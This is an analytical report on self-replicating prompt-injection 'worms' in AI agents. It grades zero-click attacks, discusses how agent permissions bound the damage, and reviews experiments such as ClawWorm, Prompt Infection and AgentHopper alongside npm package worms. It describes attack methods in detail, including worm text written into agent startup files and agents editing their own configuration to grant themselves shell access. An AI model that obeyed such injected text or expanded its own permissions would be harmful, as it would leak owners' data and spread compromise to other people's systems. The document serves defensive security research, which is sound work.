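A year earlier, Salesforce had announced that its agents would ask a person for confirmation before carrying out eight listed actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. It gave prompt injection as the reason in an advisory dated 25 August 2025, published among its *Security Advisories*. All eight actions change something, whereas the theft in SalesBleed only required the agent to look up records and produce a web address, so a company can require approval for every visible action and still lose data through steps that nobody thought of as actions.

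### Zero-click and spreading are separate properties

The table below sorts the cases by whether the attacker has to trick someone and whether the attack spreads from its victims.

| | Spreads | Does not spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-click** | Classic: the Morris worm. AI: Morris II, in the laboratory | Classic: SQL injection against a website. AI: EchoLeak |
| **User-triggered** | Classic: ILOVEYOU. AI: no clear case | Classic: a Trojan horse. AI: SearchLeak |

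"Zero-click" describes how an attack starts on a host, and "spreading" describes where the next attack comes from, so an attack can have either property without the other. EchoLeak didn't need to trick a user but stopped at one victim, while ILOVEYOU had to trick a user for each new email infection and still reached hundreds of thousands of systems. A zero-click flaw in an assistant is therefore no evidence that a worm could spread through it.

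The empty place in the table probably reflects what researchers have chosen to demonstrate. One attack that would belong there is an email that persuades its reader to paste a passage into an assistant, which then copies the passage into outgoing mail. But an attacker has little reason to rely on persuasion if the assistant reads the inbox anyway.

ZombieAgent's propagation variant doesn't fit neatly in either column, because each victim leads to new ones but the copies come from the attacker. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, offers a way to sort such cases by distinguishing agent-to-agent copying from other ways of reaching many agents, such as distributing a compromised add-on or sending everyone the same message. An attack that appears in a thousand companies on the same morning may have come from one popular add-on. In that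 case, defenders who assumed it was a worm would look for infected assistants passing it on and find none.

The properties do affect each other in practice. A worm that has to trick someone at every hop loses a potential new host each time that person is careful. The question about approving an outgoing copy arises only for attacks that spread, so it is misleading to borrow the label "zero-click" from EchoLeak for Morris II. Researchers could call EchoLeak zero-click without considering approval because nobody had to approve anything.

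### A graded definition

A click matters because it gives someone a chance to refuse, so approval should count for more than an ordinary request. Dana can't know that a worm is in her database when she asks for a draft, but it is in front of her when she reads the draft. The grades below follow this order. For attacks that don't spread, approval means approving the data being sent out.

| Grade | What has to happen | Who could stop it | Examples |
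|---|---|---|---|
| 0: user-triggered | The attacker gets someone to take a particular step | The person asked to take it | ILOVEYOU, SearchLeak |
| 1: zero-click with approval | No trick, but a person approves what goes out | The person who reads it | Morris II in the 2025 version |
| 2: zero-click in ordinary use | The user makes a normal request, and nobody approves what goes out | No user, short of giving up the assistant | ReLeak, ZombieAgent's zero-click variant, probably EchoLeak |
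| 3: fully automatic | The user does nothing | No user | The Morris worm, Morris II in the 2024 version |

Grades 1 to 3 all count as zero-click in the sense that the worm doesn't need to trick the user, so the title of Cohen and colleagues' paper is justified. But a reader told only that Morris II is zero-click may well assume it is grade 3, although the version tested on a larger scale is grade 1.

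An attack's grade depends on the settings of the product it targets. SalesBleed would be at grade 2 in a company whose employees ask the agent to look at new records, and at grade 3 in one where the agent processes every record on arrival. A worm could therefore change grade as it passed between companies with different settings. Each person who has to approve a copy also lowers the worm's reproduction number.

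A product's place on the scale depends on when its model reads new material. Copilot automatically adds incoming messages to its searchable store, as Cohen and colleagues note, but storing an email doesn't give it to the model. An assistant could be open to a grade 3 attack if it sorts or summarises mail on arrival, or if someone has scheduled it to run by itself, but not if it reads mail only when asked.

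Vendors usually don't describe the approval step in enough detail to assess it. A "send" button protects Dana only if she can see the whole message, including any quoted text, and the list of recipients. It also matters whether approval is on by default, how many customers have turned it off, and whether anything other than the user can turn it off, as happened in AgentForger. Vendors could also publish how often people edit or delete a draft before sending it, which would be much better evidence about grade 1 worms than guesses about whether users read their drafts.

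An outside tester could check most of this directly by setting up two test accounts and emailing one of them a harmless instruction to include a certain word in outgoing messages. If the word reaches the second account while nobody touches the first, the product allows grade 3. If it arrives only after the tester makes an ordinary request, but without the tester approving the message, the product allows grade 2. If it stays in a draft until the tester presses "send", the product allows grade 1. The tester would have to repeat the test many times and with different wordings, because a model that ignores an instruction once may follow it the next time.

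## How far an agent's access decides what a worm can do

If the test word turns up in the second account, one could blame the model for following an instruction in a stranger's email, or the software around it for letting a program that reads strangers' emails also send email. Few researchers would deny that both contributed, but they disagree about whether to rely on making the model less likely to follow such instructions or on limiting the access people give it.

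Matsuoka emphasizes access, arguing that testers should examine a model together with its harness because the same hostile rule can have different results. It may only produce suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), or destroy data if the harness provides cloud passwords and shared storage. A model on a machine with no network connection can't send secrets anywhere, even if someone has trained it to try.

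OpenAI has argued both for limiting what agents can do and for training models to resist attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds only up to a limit, because his employer expects some customers to fool him. It recommends limiting agents in the same way, so that a successful manipulation does little harm. It also reports that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. When GPT-Red found self-replicating injections six months later, OpenAI's announced response was more training. Cross reports that outside commentators thought companies should also limit which agents can write and what their outgoing tools can do.

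### What each permission adds

Strangers can't reach an assistant that reads only what Dana types. Once it can read her mailbox, anyone who knows her address can send text to the model. Strangers' text can also reach it through web pages, shared chat channels and add-ons.

An agent's access to private data gives the worm something to steal. The data can also help the worm spread, because an address book contains the next targets and old emails show what a normal message from the account's owner looks like.

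A worm can spread through any channel that the agent can write to and that other people's agents may read, including email, chat, shared files, code repositories and calendar invitations.

Lasting memory lets the worm survive a restart. Configuration files are especially dangerous because many agents read their duties and rules from a few text files at every start, so a worm in one of those files enters the context every time.

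An agent that runs on a schedule doesn't need a user to start it. If it checks for new work every half hour, it will read the worm, and perhaps pass it on, even while its owner is asleep.

Some agents also have a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. A shell can provide most of the other permissions, because a command can read files, contact a website or edit a configuration file.

### The lethal trifecta and what a worm needs

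In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending them its owner's data. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But people increasingly connect tools from different vendors to one agent, and no single vendor can see or fix the combination.

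The trifecta describes data theft. A prompt worm needs a different set of permissions.

| Permission or condition | For stealing data | For a prompt worm |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | Needed | Needed |
| Reads private data | Needed | Needed only if the payload uses such data |
| Sends something out | Any route to the attacker will do, even the address of an image | The route must put the worm's whole text in front of another agent |
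| Keeps text between sessions | Not needed | Needed unless the agent passes the worm on straight away |
| Runs without a user | Not needed | Not needed, but the worm spreads faster |
| The recipient's agent can also pass text on | Not needed | Needed for any further hop |

OpenAI uses *source* to mean a way to influence an agent and *sink* to mean a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack on one agent needs both. For a worm to spread, one agent's sink must also be the next agent's source.

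An agent can therefore have all three permissions in the trifecta and still be unable to spread a worm. In EchoLeak, for example, the data left through an image address that no other agent would read. An agent that reads public web pages and posts in a public forum may hold no secrets and still spread a worm well. Willison recommends removing one of the three permissions, and says the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. Removing it also stops a worm, whereas removing access to private data would protect the agent's owner but not the people the agent writes to.

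### One message and four assistants

Suppose the fake supplier's email to Dana contains three instructions for any AI that reads it: repeat this passage in everything you write, include the prices other customers pay, and run a program from a certain website. Suppose the model tries to follow all three.

Dana pastes the email into a chat-only assistant and asks whether the new delivery date is realistic. The assistant has no tools, no access to the prices and no memory of the conversation afterwards. It can give her a false answer, recommend the attacker's website or repeat the passage on her screen. The attack ends when she closes the window, unless she copies the answer into an email herself.

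A read-only email assistant can search Dana's mailbox and answer questions about it. If a worm's email tells the assistant to find her prices, it shows them to Dana, who already knows them. The assistant can also mislead her about what her customers have written, and this may happen again next month because the email stays in her mailbox. The worm can't spread, because the assistant can't send email. However, if the assistant's window automatically loads images from the web, the image requests may carry the prices to the attacker through a channel that nobody listed among the assistant's permissions.

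If Dana's assistant can send email, the text becomes a working worm. The assistant includes the passage and the prices in her next reply to a customer, unless she has to approve the message and notices them. Whether the worm spreads further depends on the permissions of the customer's assistant. If that assistant is read-only, the worm stops there, although the customer has now seen the prices.

An agent with a shell and scheduled runs can follow all three instructions without Dana. At its next run, it reads the email, downloads the program and starts it. The program may then steal passwords, rewrite the agent's configuration or install ordinary malware, and deleting the email no longer helps. An agent that runs every half hour has 144 chances to post the passage in three days, while Dana might write six emails in that time. Many of those chances would involve the same recipients, but an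 agent that refuses once may comply later.

The model followed the malicious instructions in all four cases, and the worst outcome ranged from a wrong answer to losing control of the computer. That range is the intuition behind the emphasis on access, but it assumes a model that always follows such instructions, and the experiments show that models vary a great deal in how often they do.

### Prompt Infection and the division of permissions

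An obvious precaution is to divide the trifecta among several agents, so that the one that reads emails can't open the customer database and the one that opens the database can't contact the internet. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested what happens to this division when the agents trust each other's messages.

In the simulated applications, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and passed its result along a chain of other agents. To steal data, an attack had to get through at least three of them: the reader, an agent that could open a file of personal details, and an agent that could write code to send the data out. Together, these three supplied the trifecta that none had alone. The injected text contained a task for each role and a shared note where the stolen data accumulated, and each agent copied the whole text for the next one.

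Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user requests with the three kinds of document to make 360 pairs of requests and attack phrases for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared them with an injection that the first agent relayed only once. When every agent could see the full message history, self-replication raised the success rate of these three kinds of attack by 13.92% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. Access to other agents' messages is therefore also a permission that affects how well these attacks work.

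Copying could also make an attack less effective. In data theft with more than three agents and a shared history, the injection that did not copy itself did better by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that repeating the text made an already complicated job harder for each agent.

They also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and, going by the percentages in the paper, all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double, so infecting everyone would take at least four turns in the smallest town and six in the largest. Both infections took less than twice the minimum.

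To spread, the worm's text had to be recalled by an agent as well as stored in its memory. Each agent recalled only its three highest-scoring memories, and the score included an importance rating that a model assigned. A version of the prompt that also manipulated this rating spread through the town, while a version that did not died out after three turns.

GPT-4o recognised more attacks than GPT-3.5 but carried out the rest more precisely, so a better model is not necessarily a safer one. Attacks on GPT-3.5 failed more often overall, largely because it followed the malicious instructions incorrectly. The paper states that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%, but these figures appear to be shares of the attacks that failed, since they come from a comparison of reasons for failure. Both models are now old and all the agents ran in simulations, so the percentages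 are likely to become outdated sooner than the finding that an attack can combine permissions divided among agents.

### AgentHopper and agents that change their own permissions

The following year, security researcher Johann Rehberger tried something similar on AI coding assistants that programmers were using. He had found flaws in several of them that let an injected instruction run any program on the developer's computer. *AgentHopper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he combined four of these flaws, in GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro, into what he called an AI virus.

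AgentHopper spread through code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's files and history. When a developer's assistant reads an infected file, it follows a hidden instruction to download and run a program. The program looks for other repositories on the computer, inserts the instruction into their files and uploads the changes. When another developer fetches that code and has an assistant work on it, the process repeats. Different assistants required different exploits. Heise's *39C3*, a report on a talk by Rehberger, explains that he wrote the instruction as a set of conditions so that each assistant would follow the part meant for it.

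AgentHopper combines the two kinds of AI worm. A prompt gets it into each computer, but an ordinary program with no language model to steer it does the copying, so the text doesn't degrade from hop to hop.

In three of the four products, the assistant could edit its own configuration. An injected instruction could therefore have the assistant grant itself the right to run commands, or connect a malicious tool, and then use the new access. The permissions it started with did little to limit it. Rehberger considers this a common design flaw that developers can easily fix and could catch at the planning stage.

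The worm also relied on the developer's permissions. It could upload changes only because the computer held keys to the repositories, and Rehberger notes that a passphrase on those keys or a rule protecting the project's main branch can stop malware from uploading automatically. To avoid accidents, his demonstration required his approval before it infected each repository. The vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he published. AgentHopper shows that a worm had a way to spread between different companies' assistants in 2025, but Rehberger gave no success rates or number of trials, so it is unclear how reliably one would have spread.

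### ClawWorm

ClawWorm, later renamed AgentWorm, is the best-measured case so far. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it to attack OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can join conversations on more than 50 messaging platforms, run shell commands, browse the web and install add-ons called skills from a public marketplace. The project's own data showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each time it starts, OpenClaw loads several text files into the model's instructions without checking who wrote them.

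The worm is designed to get into one of those files. An infected agent sends a message in a shared channel, and the recipient's agent adds the text to its own startup instructions. That agent then runs the payload every time it starts and passes the worm on when it answers people in shared channels. The researchers tried three routes: a web page controlled by the attacker, a malicious skill, and a chat message containing the worm's full text. They combined each route with three payloads, which gathered details about the computer, wasted its computing power, or fetched new commands from the attacker.

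Each of the nine combinations was run 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. Unmodified copies of OpenClaw ran on one machine and exchanged messages through simulated channels. A trial counted as a success only if the worm was in the file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then included the worm in its answer to a harmless message in a new channel. The overall success rate was 63%, with large differences between models.

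| Model | Worm stored | Payload ran | Worm passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

All five had the same permissions, so the differences come from the models. But the success rate also depended on how the worm arrived. Against GLM-5, the web page and the chat message succeeded 39% of the time and the malicious skill 90% of the time. Across all models, the skill succeeded in 82% of trials, the chat message in 55% and the web page in 51%. A skill's setup instructions probably look like something the owner wanted, so a model that usually rejects instructions from unknown sources may still follow those in a marketplace skill.

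Repeated attempts also helped the worm spread. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. The success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% overall with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 22% to 40% with Kimi-K2.5. How often strangers can contact an agent is also a matter of access, because an owner who sets no limit gives them more chances to infect it.

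Once the worm was in the file, no agent removed it. In a separate set of 90 trials, the worm always survived five restarts, and its payload ran again at 78% to 90% of those restarts, depending on the route.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The skill route averaged 4.8 hops and the web page 4.1. Both carry the worm in a file that doesn't change. The chat message averaged only 3.0 hops, because each model reworded the text a little and the instructions became vaguer. The skill's average was so close to the five-hop limit that the worm might have gone much further by that route without it.

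### The same worm with fewer permissions

Zhang and colleagues then varied the permissions, using four of the five models and 20 trials for each combination of route and payload.

| Setting | Worm stored | Payload ran | Worm passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands restricted or blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A worried owner would probably restrict the shell first. In the researchers' tests, this protected the computer from the payloads but left the worm almost as infectious as before, because OpenClaw edits text files and sends messages with other tools. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the payload ran, so the overall success rate under this setting is zero, which they warn is misleading. The protection may also be incomplete, because they tested a version of the command-fetching payload that used the shell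 but write elsewhere in the paper that this payload can work without one.

The sandbox instead ran all of the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded the changes at the end of the session, so the worm never reached the real configuration file. This design nearly guaranteed the zero, so the result is reassuring but narrow. To test whether the worm spread, the researchers started a new conversation after the infection. A worm that had the agent forward it immediately, in the conversation where it arrived, would not need the file, and this test would have missed it.

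OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files on GitHub from people's backups and active installations, and none of them had the sandbox on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that default permissions matter more than the ones owners could choose.

An experiment on Hermes Agent, a separate framework from OpenClaw, shows that the software around a model affects how often a worm succeeds. Hermes leaves in place the permissions the worm needs, but it scans skills for suspicious patterns and reads their full text only when a task calls for it. The original payloads failed the scan every time, so the researchers rewrote them to pass. With Minimax-M2.5 as the model on both frameworks, the adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, against 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

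### Worms that cross platforms and wake by themselves

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied how worms spread between different frameworks. They tested three open-source frameworks, named A, B and C because the developers had not finished fixing the flaws. They wrote a program that searched the frameworks' code for places where stored text later reaches the model, and it found 31. Of these, 26 fed into the part of the context that contains the current task and five into the standing instructions. Models followed hostile text more often when it appeared as part of the task, though the paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower".

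Their worm used the notes that an agent checks on a schedule for tasks. A single message in a shared channel got the agent to write the worm into those notes. At the next scheduled run, the agent read the notes and posted the worm where other agents could see it. In each framework, the worm made three hops without any human action after the first message, which would put it at grade 3. It also made three hops along a chain that crossed from one framework to another, with no changes for the new platform. Prompt worms can cross platforms more easily than classic worms because agents running on different software can all read English.

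Zha and Wang reason that an outbreak could take only minutes where agents wake often, but they publish no measured times. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, both for one hop and for several, but they don't give the number of trials. They take this compliance as a sign that the weakness lies in the architecture rather than in any particular model. Two models are weak evidence about models in general, especially given ClawWorm's range of 40% to 84%.

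Their results on permissions in framework A are more informative. Switching off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but not from surviving, while switching off file writing did the reverse. Only switching off both prevented both, but then the agent couldn't do its normal work. Zha and Wang conclude that ordinary permissions are an inadequate control, because the worm only does things the agent is allowed to do, and they propose controlling the order of reading, writing and acting instead. This seems to underrate permissions. Switching off messaging alone stopped the spread completely, and someone whose main concern is the people downstream might accept an agent that can keep notes but can't send messages.

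They also claim that reading is more dangerous for an agent than writing, since hostile text changes what the agent decides to do next. This usefully corrects the habit of treating "read-only" as "safe". But the read-only email assistant in Dana's example could do little more than mislead her, so reading is dangerous mainly when the agent also has some way to act.

Limiting one agent's access can fail to contain a worm if that agent can pass it to another with more permissions. In one test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages passed the worm to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's commands. The attacker did not have to reach the second agent directly because it trusted the first, which could receive messages from strangers.

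Matsuoka uses an invented example to show what such connections do to the spread. Suppose one infected networked agent infects on average *a* = 0.75 other networked agents and *b* = 0.40 more isolated ones. One infected isolated agent infects *c* = 0.55 networked agents and *d* = 0.45 isolated ones. Since *a* and *d* are both below one, an outbreak confined to either group would die out. But infections also travel from one group to the other and back, and with *a* and *d* below one the outbreak grows if

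*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Here *bc* is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.1375, so the worm spreads, with each generation about 9% larger than the last. If the isolated agents accepted half as much material from the networked ones, *b* would fall to 0.20 and *bc* to 0.11, and the outbreak would die out. A company that checked each group's permissions separately would have found no problem with either group.

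### Gullibility or access

One can write the expected harm from a hostile message as

H = Σ *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the harmful actions the agent's access allows, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the model performs action *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the harm it would do. Training lowers the *p*ᵢ, while removing a permission deletes terms from the sum. Access therefore sets the worst case, and gullibility decides how often something close to it happens.

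Willison argues for concentrating on access because a small *p* isn't good enough. He considers a defence that stops 99% of attacks a failure by security standards, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI reports that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, written like an ordinary office email, worked half the time in testing. Repeated attempts can't make an agent use a permission it lacks, unless it can restore that permission itself, as Rehberger's agent could.

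This argument is stronger for theft than for spread. If each infected host exposes five others, the worm dies out once its chance of infecting each one falls below 20%. A model that failed 1% of the time would therefore be excellent protection against an epidemic, though still inadequate for protecting a company's secrets. The infection rate was well above 20% for all five models tested in ClawWorm, but they dated from early 2026 or earlier and did not include the most capable commercial models.

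People who would rather improve the model than restrict its access can point out that agents have these permissions because the permissions are useful. Dana's assistant needs to read strangers' emails, know her prices and send replies. A human assistant would need the same trifecta, and Dana would rely on his judgement. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

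Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude can change the outcome even when its access stays the same. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuading one another, and that survived in files when an agent's context was reset. The ideas did not spread to agents that were explicitly warned about them. Warnings were less effective against ClawWorm. The strictest ones that Zhang and colleagues found in public use forbade the agent to change its own files on a stranger's instructions, and reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%.

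Changes to the system around the model have had larger effects. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four architectural changes to a six-agent system reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, and ClawWorm's sandbox reduced it to zero. But the attackers in these tests mostly couldn't redesign their attacks for the new setting. When Zhang and colleagues redesigned the worm for Hermes, much of its success returned.

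To show whether access or the choice of model matters more, a study would need to vary permissions with the same model and vary models with the same permissions. ClawWorm comes closest, since it includes both comparisons. The attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across models, while changing permissions cut the success rate of individual stages from over 70% to zero. On this evidence, access is the more dependable control over what a worm can do, and the choice of model has a smaller effect on how often it succeeds. However, the published permission results pool four models, so they don't show whether a more resistant model with wide access is safer than a more vulnerable one with narrow access, which is the choice a buyer faces.

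A better test would run every model with every set of permissions, from chat-only to a shell with scheduled runs, and let the attacker adapt to each combination. It would record theft, survival and spread to a second host separately, because a single success rate hid ClawWorm's carriers. It would also measure how much ordinary work the agent still completed. If the best models kept the worm below the threshold for spread even with full permissions and an adaptive attacker, the main reasons to restrict agents would be theft and damage. If every model failed to keep the worm below that threshold, owners would have to decide which of the agent's jobs to give up.

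## Whether a laboratory worm would spread in deployed systems

The threshold for spread depends on people's habits as well as on the model they use. A worm gets further if infected users write to many new people, and less far if they read their drafts. A simple formula for an email worm's reproduction number combines these factors:

R = *n* × *D* × *c* × *s* × *a*

- *n* is the number of messages a day that an infected user sends to new correspondents;
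- *D* is the number of days the user's assistant stays infected;
- *c* is the chance that a message carries a working copy of the worm;
- *s* is the share of recipients who have a vulnerable assistant;
- *a* is the share of infected drafts that go out without anyone noticing the copy.

### What the formula gives for Morris II

Only *c* comes from an experiment. Cohen and colleagues put it at about 0.2 for replies and expanded drafts when the assistant retrieved 20 emails. The other values here are illustrations, not estimates. If *n* is 10 and *D* is 5, then

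R = 10 × 5 × 0.2 × *s* × *a* = 10 × *s* × *a*

The table shows R for several values of *s* and for two values of *c*.

| *c* | *s* | R if every draft goes out (*a* = 1) | R if one draft in ten goes out (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

If half of the recipients have vulnerable assistants and every draft goes out, each host infects five others and the worm spreads fast. If people catch nine in ten of those drafts, each host infects an average of 0.5 others and the worm dies out. With *c* at 0.2, whether the worm spreads depends almost entirely on *s* and *a*, and nobody has published values for either.

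With *c* at 0.01, the worm dies out even if everyone has a vulnerable assistant and nobody reads drafts. *c* could be that low because the model usually resists injections, or because the model from the experiment is used with a much larger mailbox, from which the assistant retrieves the worm less often.

Ten new correspondents a day is also a lot for one person. If Dana writes two emails a day, each to somebody different, R falls from 5 to 1 with *s* at 0.5 and *a* at 1. But an unnoticed infection may last longer than five days, since a stored email can stay in a mailbox for years. Even with *c* at 0.01 and *s* at 0.5, if every draft went out, R would reach 1 after 20 days, though by then the user would have written to 200 new people.

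### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *c* as constant, but Morris II copied itself less reliably after many hops. This decline would mainly stop a worm whose R was only slightly above one. Morris II still worked more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, and with R at 5, the 11th hop alone would produce nearly 49 million new infections if there were enough people to infect.

Shared correspondents probably matter more. Dana and her colleagues write to many of the same customers, so some of their infected emails would reach assistants that already carry the worm. An outbreak could quickly infect most of the assistants in one company and then spread slowly to other companies.

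Some people also write far more email than others. Suppose one host in ten infects 50 others and the rest infect nobody. R is again 5, but an outbreak that starts with one randomly chosen host ends there nine times out of ten. An attacker could improve the odds by emailing more people at the start. With 20 initial hosts, the chance that at least one passes the worm on is about 88%.

The formula also treats all vulnerable assistants as alike. Matsuoka's invented example of networked and isolated agents showed how an outbreak can grow by moving back and forth between two groups even if it would die out in either group alone. In a second version, the company checks imported material, restricts messages between agents and removes infections faster, and each generation of infections is only 38% as large as the last. These numbers are also made up, but the example gives a company reason to measure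 the traffic between its systems as well as the spread within each.

Finally, the payload affects *a*. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide the copied instructions from a human reader, but the stolen data would still be visible in the message. A worm that steals nothing might therefore spread further than one that includes stolen data in every email.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

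An email worm has to get past people who read drafts, but agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in late January 2026, could post without anyone approving each message. In the Ars Technica article *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, Edwards (2026) reported that the site had more than 770,000 registered agents belonging to about 17,000 human accounts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that ClawWorm later attacked in a laboratory.

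These conditions would suit a prompt worm. Nobody had to press "send", so *a* was close to 1. Most agents ran the same software, so *s* could be high. A single post could also reach many more readers than an email. If 1,000 agents read an infected post and only one in 500 posted a working copy, R would be 2.

Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found hidden prompt injections in 506 Moltbook posts, or 2.6% of their sample. Cisco found a malicious OpenClaw skill that sent data to outside servers. It ranked first in the skill repository because somebody had inflated its popularity.

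Neither finding shows that a prompt copied itself. The 506 posts could have come from a few people posting repeatedly, and the number does not show how many agents obeyed or repeated the instructions. The skill reached its victims through a ranking, so no infected agent had to pass it on.

A larger study that Matsuoka cites had similar results, examining 98,380 public agent add-ons, called skills, from two registries and confirming that 157 were malicious. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Criminals were attacking agents by early 2026, but the study found no outbreak that spread by itself.

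Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let anyone change any post on Moltbook. An attacker could have added instructions to posts that hundreds of thousands of agents were checking every four hours. The database also exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to start a worm.

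Another project, MoltBunker, was advertised as a way for agents to "clone themselves" by copying their skill files to servers around the world, in exchange for a cryptocurrency. Some people on X speculated that the agents had built it so that they could survive. Edwards thought it more likely that a person had built it to make money from OpenClaw users.

He nevertheless wrote that the OpenClaw ecosystem had every component needed for an outbreak. That may be true, but Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for each step of an attack as evidence that the whole attack has occurred. Steps that work separately can still fail too often when combined.

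Prompt worms may have failed to spread on Moltbook because the agents' models often refused the instructions, rather than because such worms can't spread even in ideal conditions. Most users connected OpenClaw to Claude or GPT, and the project recommended Claude Opus 4.5 partly for its resistance to prompt injection. The models in the ClawWorm tests, all from other companies, passed the worm on much more readily. It may also be that nobody competent tried, since the network was only days old when the warnings appeared.

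### Shai-Hulud and the worms in software packages

The Shai-Hulud worm did spread among software developers in 2025 and 2026, but it consisted of code. It infects packages on npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made JavaScript software. When a developer installs an infected package, the malware runs automatically and searches the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it publishes infected versions of other packages the developer maintains, which spread the worm to people who install them.

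Ordinary code does all of this copying, and no language model has to read an instruction. The worm would work without AI assistants, so it's a classic worm under the definitions used here, even when its victims are AI companies.

Variants kept appearing in 2026. *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, an Italian news article from IlSoftware.it, puts the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign at 314 packages. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that a variant called ChainDrop hit more than 400 packages with two billion installs a month in August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count three times as high. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new releases in September,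 after 111 days without one.

The case closest to AI agents came on 8 October 2026, when somebody published an infected version of a package for Tensorlake, a platform that runs agents and the code they write in isolated environments. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's note *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the isolation didn't help because developers install the package on their own machines, outside the sandbox. The malware stole configuration files for AI tools along with other credentials. To discourage a clean-up, it was also designed to wipe the victim's home directory under some conditions if they revoked a stolen token.

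Researchers spotted the infected version about 11 minutes after its release. The package has about 12,000 downloads a week, so if these are spread evenly, about 13 people or automated systems would have downloaded it by then. The average package in Muncaster's count of ChainDrop has about five million installs a month, or more than 1,200 every 11 minutes. Detection this fast can therefore keep R low for a minor package but be too late for a popular one.

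AI is beginning to play a part in launching these worms. In October 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog found a worm called testmetest in 42 code repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. IlSoftware.it reports that the worm used the automatic-execution features of AI coding assistants. The assistant launched the malware, which still copied itself as code.

Coding agents may also increase the number of victims per infected package. In Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), the security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. Bloom sells security products and based its estimates on a few dozen organisations, so the figures may not be typical. If they are roughly right, agents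 could make package worms spread faster even without a prompt worm.

Shai-Hulud and similar worms show that a worm can still reach hundreds of packages in a modern, closely watched ecosystem. They are little help in estimating *c* for a prompt worm, because a model may ignore the instructions it reads, while code runs the same way on nearly every machine.

### No confirmed prompt worm by December 2026

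As of December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a prompt worm spreading among deployed systems, though some reports from that autumn might give a different impression.

On 21 October, Symantec described a malicious agent that it had caught with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent looked for exposed language models and used them to plan its attacks, so other people paid for the computing. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. It was also instructed to reinfect compromised systems.

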